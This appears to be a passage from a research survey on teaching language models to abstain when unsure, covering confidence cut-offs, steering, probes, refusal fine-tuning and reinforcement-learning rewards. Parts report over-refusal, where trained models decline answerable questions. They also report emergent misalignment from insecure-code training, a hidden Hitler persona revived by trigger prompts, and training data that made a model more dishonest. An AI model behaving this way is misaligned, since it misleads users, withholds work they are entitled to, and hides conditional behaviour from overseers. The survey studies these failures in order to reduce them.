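### Answering only above a cut-off

In selective answering, the model answers every question, but a program gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those below a cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions for which the system gives the user an answer, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. If all mistakes count equally, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

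The score usually comes from one of three sources:

- the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer
- how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly
- the model's own statement of how confident it is

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these (invented) results.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
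| 55% | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Raising the cut-off lowers the error rate but also withholds some right answers. The score in the last column is one point for each right answer minus three for each wrong one.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Error rate | Right answers withheld | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24.0% | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 90% | 18.9% | 3 | 22 |
| 75% | 70% | 11.4% | 14 | 38 |
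| 90% | 40% | 5.0% | 38 | 32 |

The best of these cut-offs is 75%, as the formula for penalties predicts. If a wrong answer cost nine points, 90% would be best.

The confidence scores in this example are calibrated, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is convenient but not essential. If the model had reported 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% for the four groups, a developer could still find a good cut-off by testing the model on questions with known answers. But right answers must generally score higher than wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, a cut-off would reduce coverage and leave the error rate at about 24%.

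### How well the scores work for reasoning models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with their accuracy. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, and the models were most overconfident on hard questions.

One test asks a model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. Reasoning models stated an average probability of 53.5%, when the true average was 54.2%. Other models stated 66.5%, when the true average was 52.8%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found reasoning models better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. The advantage is less consistent on factual questions,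 according to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), which also found that open reasoning models said "I don't know" less often than ordinary ones. A model can therefore be better calibrated and still be less likely to abstain.

The usefulness of a cut-off depends more on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one.

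| Score | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Averaging stated confidence with agreement worked better with two runs than either measure alone did with eight. Needing fewer runs is useful because each run of a reasoning model produces another long chain of thought. But even the combined score ranks a quarter of such pairs wrongly in the last column, and it reached only 0.654 on law questions.

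Some models' confidence is useless for identifying their wrong answers. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models decide whether to keep or withdraw each of 524 answers, and whether to bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7% when only the 30% of answers it was most confident in were counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its answers, and the few it withdrew were right just as often as the ones it kept.

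DeepSeek R1 did the reverse of what was intended, as only 25.3% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew. Its choices therefore did contain information about correctness, and it may have misinterpreted the two options. Either way, a developer who used these scores without checking them would have shown users mostly errors. These results come from a single benchmark, and asking in another way might give different ones.

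A model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Confidence scores also work less well on underspecified questions. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers and one with a necessary detail removed. They rated 16 confidence scores on five models, on a scale from 0 (equivalent to discarding answers at random) to 1 (discarding the worst answers first). The best score's rating fell from 0.644 on the complete questions to 0.427 when they mixed in the underspecified ones, and the other 15 ratings also fell.

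A model that always assumes the dog weighs 20 kg will give the same dose every time, so it will seem to know the answer. The opposite can happen when a question has many right answers. Asked to name a desert animal, a model may say "camel" once and "fennec fox" the next time, which looks like doubt although both are correct. A cut-off therefore works better when the model lacks knowledge than when the question is underspecified.

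### Adding an "unanswerable" direction

Steering can act on the model before it gives an answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a suitable direction in two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question came with a passage that might not contain the answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions at each layer, at several token positions between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. Each difference is a candidate direction.
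2. Add each candidate to the activations on a separate set of questions, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

The chosen direction can also be used to detect unanswerable questions. The researchers measured how far a question's activations pointed along it, and classified the question as unanswerable if the result exceeded a cut-off. On the dataset used to find the direction, this method detected 84% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma. An ordinary trained classifier did slightly better, at 87% and 86%. But on other datasets, the direction's detection rate fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for the classifier. The direction worked less well for questions with false premises.

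Steering with the direction was much less selective. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, a selectivity of 0.016. Subtracting the direction at the same strength gave rates of 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction controls whether the models abstain, but adding it strongly makes them abstain almost regardless of whether the question is answerable. Step 2 may contribute to this, since it favours directions that produce the word "unanswerable" whether or not the word is appropriate.

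### Uncertain and confident errors

Weaker steering does affect some answers more than others, though not in the most useful way. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) gave three open models 4,000 factual questions and allowed them to say "I don't know". They collected one main answer and five random samples for each question. If none of the six was right, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the main answer, and confident when at least four did.

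They then steered the models towards "unknown", using the difference in average activations between questions where none of the six answers was right and questions where at least one was. The table shows the increase in abstention, in percentage points.

| Main answer before steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
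| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Steering removed many uncertain errors and rarely affected correct answers. But it affected confident errors about as rarely, so it did not seem to separate them from correct answers.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, suggest a reason. When they let models abstain on multiple-choice questions, the models behaved as if they answered only when an internal confidence exceeded a threshold. Steering that confidence in Gemma 3 27B moved its abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. Suppose a model answers when its confidence c is above T, and steering lowers c by δ. The push then changes only the answers for which

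$$T < c \le T + \delta$$

Uncertain errors are likely to be in this range, but confident errors are well above it, as are most correct answers. A push strong enough to remove the confident errors would also remove those correct answers.

This limits what steering can achieve, because confident errors are often more common than uncertain ones. Gemma 3 12B made 576 confident errors and 328 uncertain ones. The percentages in the table imply that steering removed about 12 of the confident errors and 59 of the uncertain ones, leaving more than 90% of the total. Selective answering based on agreement would miss the same confident errors, so combining it with steering may add little. Many pattern-completion errors are probably confident ones, since most models in the car wash test were wrong in every repeated run.

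The asymmetry may partly reflect how Sadeghi and Becker built the direction. Most of their examples without a right answer were questions the model had already abstained on, so the direction mainly separates those questions from ones the model could answer. A direction based only on wrong answers might work on more of the confident errors, but they did not try one.

They also tried steering only when a probe flagged the question. In Llama, this cut the rise in abstention on correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. In Gemma, it kept nearly all the benefit, but steering on every question had raised abstention on correct answers only slightly, so there was little to reduce.

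### Gaps that appear during the work

A signal taken from the prompt may come too early. Hasanov and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-2B by strengthening features associated with correct abstention and weakening those associated with answering. On maths problems, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 2.1 points, a better trade-off than they got with their prompt. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, abstention rose by 2.4 points and the overall balance became slightly worse.

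Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the features capture faults visible in the prompt, whereas a gap in a MuSiQue question appears only after some reasoning. For example, a question might ask which river flows through an author's birthplace. If the passages name the town but no river, the model has to find the town before it can notice that the river is missing.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They had also found the features using maths problems, so the features may not transfer well to reading passages. Lavi and colleagues had some success on MuSiQue with a signal taken before the reply, but they used larger models and a direction derived from that dataset. The limit is firmer for agents. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch", the agent can't tell from the prompt how many branches fit that description and has to list them to find out.

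### Monitoring the reasoning

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* describes a way to monitor a reasoning model as it works. After each segment of reasoning, a probe uses the model's activations to estimate how likely the problem is to be unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a cut-off, the system inserts an instruction to make no unstated assumptions, and to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything is missing. The system can also end the reasoning early.

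The researchers tested it on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable maths problems. The original prompt already told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, so the figures measure what the monitor adds beyond that instruction.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
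| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 2.5 points, or seven problems. The monitor also saved computation, cutting the Llama model's average output on unanswerable problems from 5,088 tokens to 2,419. On a second, easier set of maths problems, abstention rose less, by 7 to 30 points.

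However, much of the improvement came from runs that had previously given no answer. The Llama model had often kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. Of its 44-point gain in abstention, about 32 points came from fewer unfinished runs and 12 from fewer invented answers. In Qwen3-8B, invented answers fell only from 16.6% to 12.4%. It helps users when a model says "I don't know" instead of running out of tokens, but the method prevents fewer false answers than the gains in abstention suggest.

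The probe seems to provide information that the model's written output does not. An alternative version repeatedly prompted the model for a provisional answer and intervened if the answer was "I don't know". With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this raised abstention to 41.6%, compared with 73.9% using the probe.

The inserted instruction also mattered. When the researchers removed it and only ended the reasoning early, Qwen3-8B abstained more often than before, but its rate of invented answers also rose, from 16.6% to 30.3%. Many runs that would have gone on too long now ended in a guess.

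## Can fine-tuning on examples teach restraint without the lesson spreading too far?

Prompts, cut-offs and monitors work only while someone applies them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" could do so without outside help. But the examples have to show when to say it, and the model may learn a broader or narrower rule than the developer intended.

### Labels that fit the model

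Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a method that many later ones build on:

1. Ask the model each training question once and compare its reply with the correct answer.
2. Write a training example that gives the correct answer and asks whether the model is sure. End it with "I am sure" if the model was right in step 1, and with "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

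Many successors replace the answer to a missed question with "I don't know".

The labels have to match what the particular model can answer correctly. Suppose one model can name the capital of Burkina Faso and another can't. Training both to answer "Ouagadougou" reinforces a correct answer in the first model, but it teaches the second to give an answer it had no basis for. If that happens often, the second model may learn to always answer. Training both to say "I don't know" would teach the first model to withhold an answer it could have given correctly. Developers therefore can't simply reuse one model's labels for another, and *KARL* (2026) criticises the approach for needing extensive tests of each new model.

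Zhang and colleagues tested three early Llama-type models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the models refused 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those figures cover only unanswerable questions, so they don't measure how often the models wrongly refused answerable ones.

The results on answerable questions from new subjects were mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On one set of facts, the largest model scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the middle-sized model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1. They nevertheless describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks.

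### How far refusal training transfers

A single attempt is a poor test of whether a model can answer a question reliably. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions with four options each and picks at random on the other 40. It will get about 10 of those 40 right by chance. If every question it answers correctly is labelled "sure", about 10 of the 70 questions with that label will be lucky guesses.

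An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that such noise leads to both over-refusal and continued guessing. Their method, GeoDe, trains a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it will answer a question correctly. They then fine-tune the model only on the quarter of questions where the probe's prediction is clearest, using that prediction as the label.

They trained two models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and also tested them on three other question sets. To get a high score below, a model must do well both at answering the questions that the original model got right and at abstaining on those it got wrong.

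| | TriviaQA (used in training) | Search queries | Science exams | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

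GeoDe improved Qwen3-8B by 14.4 points over a simple prompt on the training dataset, but by only about 2 points on each of the other datasets. Llama 3 gained more, especially on science questions, where the prompt had hardly made it abstain.

The combined score also doesn't show when a model gets better at abstaining but worse at answering. On search queries, R-Tuning raised Llama 3's score for abstaining from 56.3 to 78.1 but lowered its score for answering from 61.4 to 47.0. The model probably declined many questions it could have answered. With GeoDe, the answering score fell only to 54.0. Similarly, of the training variants compared in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the one that refused unanswerable questions most reliably also had the lowest precision.

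Different kinds of refusal training can interfere with each other too. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), training models to refuse harmful requests and then to refuse questions they couldn't answer substantially reduced their general ability. Training them in the opposite order avoided this.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests one reason why transfer is limited. A model sometimes invents an answer about a subject it knows almost nothing about, and sometimes relies on a real but misleading association, for example by naming the city where a politician made her career as her birthplace. When the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions that led to the first kind of error, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on misleading associations instead, it refused only 23.5% of the questions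 about unfamiliar subjects. The activations behind these associations varied too much for the model to learn a consistent signal. This makes pattern-completion errors harder to train away, since many of them come from familiar associations.

### Training on counter-examples

If a model applies a template too widely, an obvious remedy is to train it on cases where the template fails. Fascendini and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning on their altered riddles would help, and no later test seems to have settled it.

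The closest evidence comes from *MatheMagic* (2025), which gives familiar mathematical symbols new meanings. To invent an example, "+" might mean "multiply". Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the training problems by up to 60.6%, but the model largely failed on new ones. Training on one kind of change made it worse at all the others. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning to check which rule applied.

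This result shows why a high score on the trained format is weak evidence of a general improvement. It doesn't show that training on riddles would fail, because the study used one small model, and working out a new meaning for a symbol is harder than noticing that Monday is three days after Friday.

Training only on altered riddles could also teach a model to take every riddle literally, so the training data should include unaltered riddles. The test should use pairs the model hasn't seen. To find out whether the lesson extends beyond riddles, researchers would need to test the model on something like the car wash pairs.

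### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour much further than intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

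Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that the original rates of misaligned answers to test questions were roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. On the original tests, training on the same flawed code didn't have it either when the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes. The models therefore seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code unasked.

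Later "weird generalization" experiments used data that looked harmless. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were in the 19th century. Another mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. After this training, GPT-4.1 normally still said it was ChatGPT, but when asked for that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

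These results resemble the problem with number series, where many rules fit the same five numbers. The bird data fit both a narrow lesson, "use old names for birds", and a broader one, "write like someone from the 19th century".

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to confidently make things up about one subject also did so about others, including health and car maintenance. Confident guesses in one part of the training data could therefore undermine restraint by making a model guess more on other subjects.

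Ordinary training data can also have side effects. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had increased the model's dishonesty. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unintended habits in models trained on Tülu 3's data to simple causes, such as a correlation the developers hadn't noticed.

Such effects are hard to spot by reading the data. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers samples from 64 datasets, and the participants correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%. Ye and colleagues built the datasets to have unexpected effects, so people might do better on typical data.

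Reported rates of emergent misalignment call for some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that they can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or cut-off, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Training on only one narrow subject may also exaggerate the problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves strong traces of the subject in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that mixing in ordinary pretraining text removes most of them.

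### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) try to limit the spread by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. In their simplest experiment, they rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. They wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model replied in English, often in capitals.

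A small calculation shows why this might work. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower −ln p for each token in the example, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If z is the score from which the model computes that probability, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The pressure to raise the token's score is therefore proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction reduces the pressure from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general.

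Two further results support this explanation. Adding a prompt that described the unwanted behaviour prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similar prompt without that description didn't. In another experiment, after the researchers taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" also worked as an inoculation against Spanish.

The same method, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. Drake and Eberstadt replicated the effect on Qwen2.5-32B with a prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0%, and the share of the model's code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%. Inoculation can therefore weaken the narrow lesson as well as its spread, which is welcome for insecure code but would be a problem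 if the developer wanted the model to learn that lesson.

Inoculation can also suppress more than intended. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it use capitals less often. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found cases of "overinoculation", in which training with a prompt that asked for too much of a trait reduced that trait.

### Behaviour that comes back

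The main weakness of inoculation is that the model may learn to produce the behaviour under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the models were tested without any added prompt, inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of the ten. When the researchers restored the instruction, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time, far more often than models trained without inoculation.

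Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. But the results depended heavily on the wording. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Suppressed behaviour returned most strongly under prompts whose activations were similar to those of the inoculation prompt. An instruction and its negation share a subject and most of their words, so they may produce similar activations even though they mean opposite things.

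The source of the training examples also matters. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, related harmless prompts produced no misalignment. The problem also varies a good deal between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721, in line with the low rate originally reported for that model under harmless prompts.

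Diluting bad data with good data has a similar weakness, because the usual test can miss the misalignment that remains. When insecure code made up 20% of the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python strings.

A wanted behaviour can become conditional in the same way. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on a mixture in which half the prompts told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The model learned to abstain only when told to, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when the researchers left that instruction out of the test.

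*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes repairing inoculated models by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This treats the prompt as a trigger that the model should unlearn, but the developer has to know which prompts to include in training.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the activations instead of the prompt. The developer first looks for directions that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes the part of the activations that lies along each chosen direction. For a direction v of length 1, this is

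$$h \to h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

During fine-tuning, the developer removes a direction from the model's activations, so training can't use it to improve the model's answers and must fit the examples another way. The developer stops removing the direction when the model is in use. Drake and Eberstadt report that this method reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

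*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that finding the directions requires special interpretability tools for each model and people to interpret the results, and it proposes stopping the fine-tuning earlier instead. Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler variant, which removes a single direction computed from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%.

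They conclude that the model kept the narrow skill, because it wrote insecure code about as often as the model with a random direction removed (both 8% to 10%). But the rate with no direction removed was about 28%, so removing even a random direction seems to have weakened what the model learned. The experiment also used only one training run per condition.

Steering a model away from a misaligned direction during training can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a smaller Qwen model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. This happened in all three training runs, and steering with random directions didn't cause it. They take the result as a warning against assuming that removing a direction always helps.

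The warning is reasonable, but the medical experiment doesn't show that concept ablation itself would double the misalignment, because steering and ablation are different operations. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, αv, from the activations. The model can still fit the bad advice by learning to add αv back, and that addition remains once the steering stops. Ablation removes anything the model adds along v at the layers where the method acts, so training has no such reason to add it.

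Inoculation and ablation seem unlikely to solve over-refusal. Tan and colleagues could separate Spanish from capitals because an instruction can elicit one without the other. Justified abstention and over-refusal use the same words and differ only in when the model says them, so a training prompt such as "You decline every question" would make both more likely and might stop the model from learning either. Ablation would likewise weaken both if they depend on the same direction, as they largely seemed to when Lavi and colleagues steered models towards "unanswerable". For abstention, adding answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones is probably more useful, because the model can then learn from the examples when to answer and when to abstain.

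## Can reinforcement learning reward a model for not answering?

Reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning on examples, scores replies that the model writes itself. Developers can therefore give "I don't know" a score between those for a right answer and a wrong one. Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

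### Learning from a group of answers

For each training question, the model writes a group of G responses, and a program or another language model gives each one a reward r. GRPO then computes each response's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. More exactly, it adjusts the weights to raise the group's average of

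$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a good response once it has become 20% more probable, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much in a single update. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model.

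Suppose a model answers the prednisone question four times and makes up a dose each time. None of the answers is correct, so all four get a reward of 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if one response instead points out that the dog's weight is missing, but the scheme rewards only correct answers.

If abstaining earns 1, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each made-up dose has an advantage of −0.58. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to abstain.

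The size of the reward makes no difference in this example. If abstaining earned only 0.3, the mean and standard deviation would shrink in proportion, and the advantage would still be 1.73. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that when all but one of the responses in a group get the same reward, the advantage of the remaining response always has magnitude √(G − 1). The exact reward values affect the advantages only when a group contains at least three different rewards.

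GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model already produces, so a reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains. If it abstains with probability p, the chance that a group of G sampled responses contains at least one abstention is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, a model that abstains once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance, so more than 99% of unanswerable questions produce no abstention to reward. At p = 20%, the chance is 83%.

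Developers therefore often start with a supervised warm-up, fine-tuning the model on a modest number of examples of the behaviour they want. *REIN* (2026) uses a prompt for the same purpose. The prompt contains an explicit "I don't know" cue in the first phase of reinforcement learning, and the second phase removes the cue but keeps the reward.

### A reward between right and wrong

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

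In GRPO, this works through the balance of right and wrong answers in each group. If a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of 0.30. With two right answers and one wrong one, its advantage is −0.30. (Wei and colleagues describe every group that contains a right answer as discouraging abstention, but this is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.)

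They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-valued reward, which gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, and with a version of R-Tuning. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B with and without documents to consult. The remaining replies were abstentions.

| | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | Without: right | Without: wrong |
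|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers, but the model almost stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward removed more than 60% of the original model's wrong answers, with little or no loss of right ones. It also transferred well to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was not used in training. The model abstained on 2.7% of these problems, compared with 91.3% for the R-Tuning model, and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before.

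Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

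The paper recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best score, defined as right answers minus wrong ones. But this score also counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would outscore the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### When a model stops answering altogether

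In theory, a larger penalty for wrong answers should make a model answer only when it is very confident. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using GSM8K. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering every question scored 0.701 − 0.299λ on average, which is positive when λ is below 2.34.

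| Penalty λ | Should answer if confidence is above | Abstains after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more |

With the largest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It seems to have learned whether answering increased its reward on average, but not which problems it could solve. The training lasted only 100 steps, so a longer run might have ended differently.

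Che and colleagues saw the same collapse on factual questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps. The model could still answer them correctly 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

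Their explanation is that all questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, so losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. Recovery is then slow because every training signal that could change the probability of answering, σ, contains the factor σ(1 − σ), which is about 0.001 when σ is 0.1%. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model contains the same factor, so it can't restore the model's original behaviour. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress. In one run with a larger, 7-billion-weight model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model started answering again.

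GRPO adds another distortion. Once the model almost always abstains, a single right answer in a group of G responses gets an advantage of √(G − 1), and a single wrong answer gets −√(G − 1), whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Training then favours answering when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, although a penalty of 9 should raise that threshold to 90%.

Wei and colleagues avoided this distortion because they used a penalty of 1, for which 50% is the correct threshold. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei's training questions may also have been easy enough for a model to gain reward by answering them all. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Wei's method also worked when the models had no documents, and in that setting the original models gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG's test questions.

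*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds, with the aim of preventing collapse. The reward is higher for questions the model rarely answers correctly, and it falls when the model abstains too often overall.

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to abstain from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c, for a total reward of

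$$2Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

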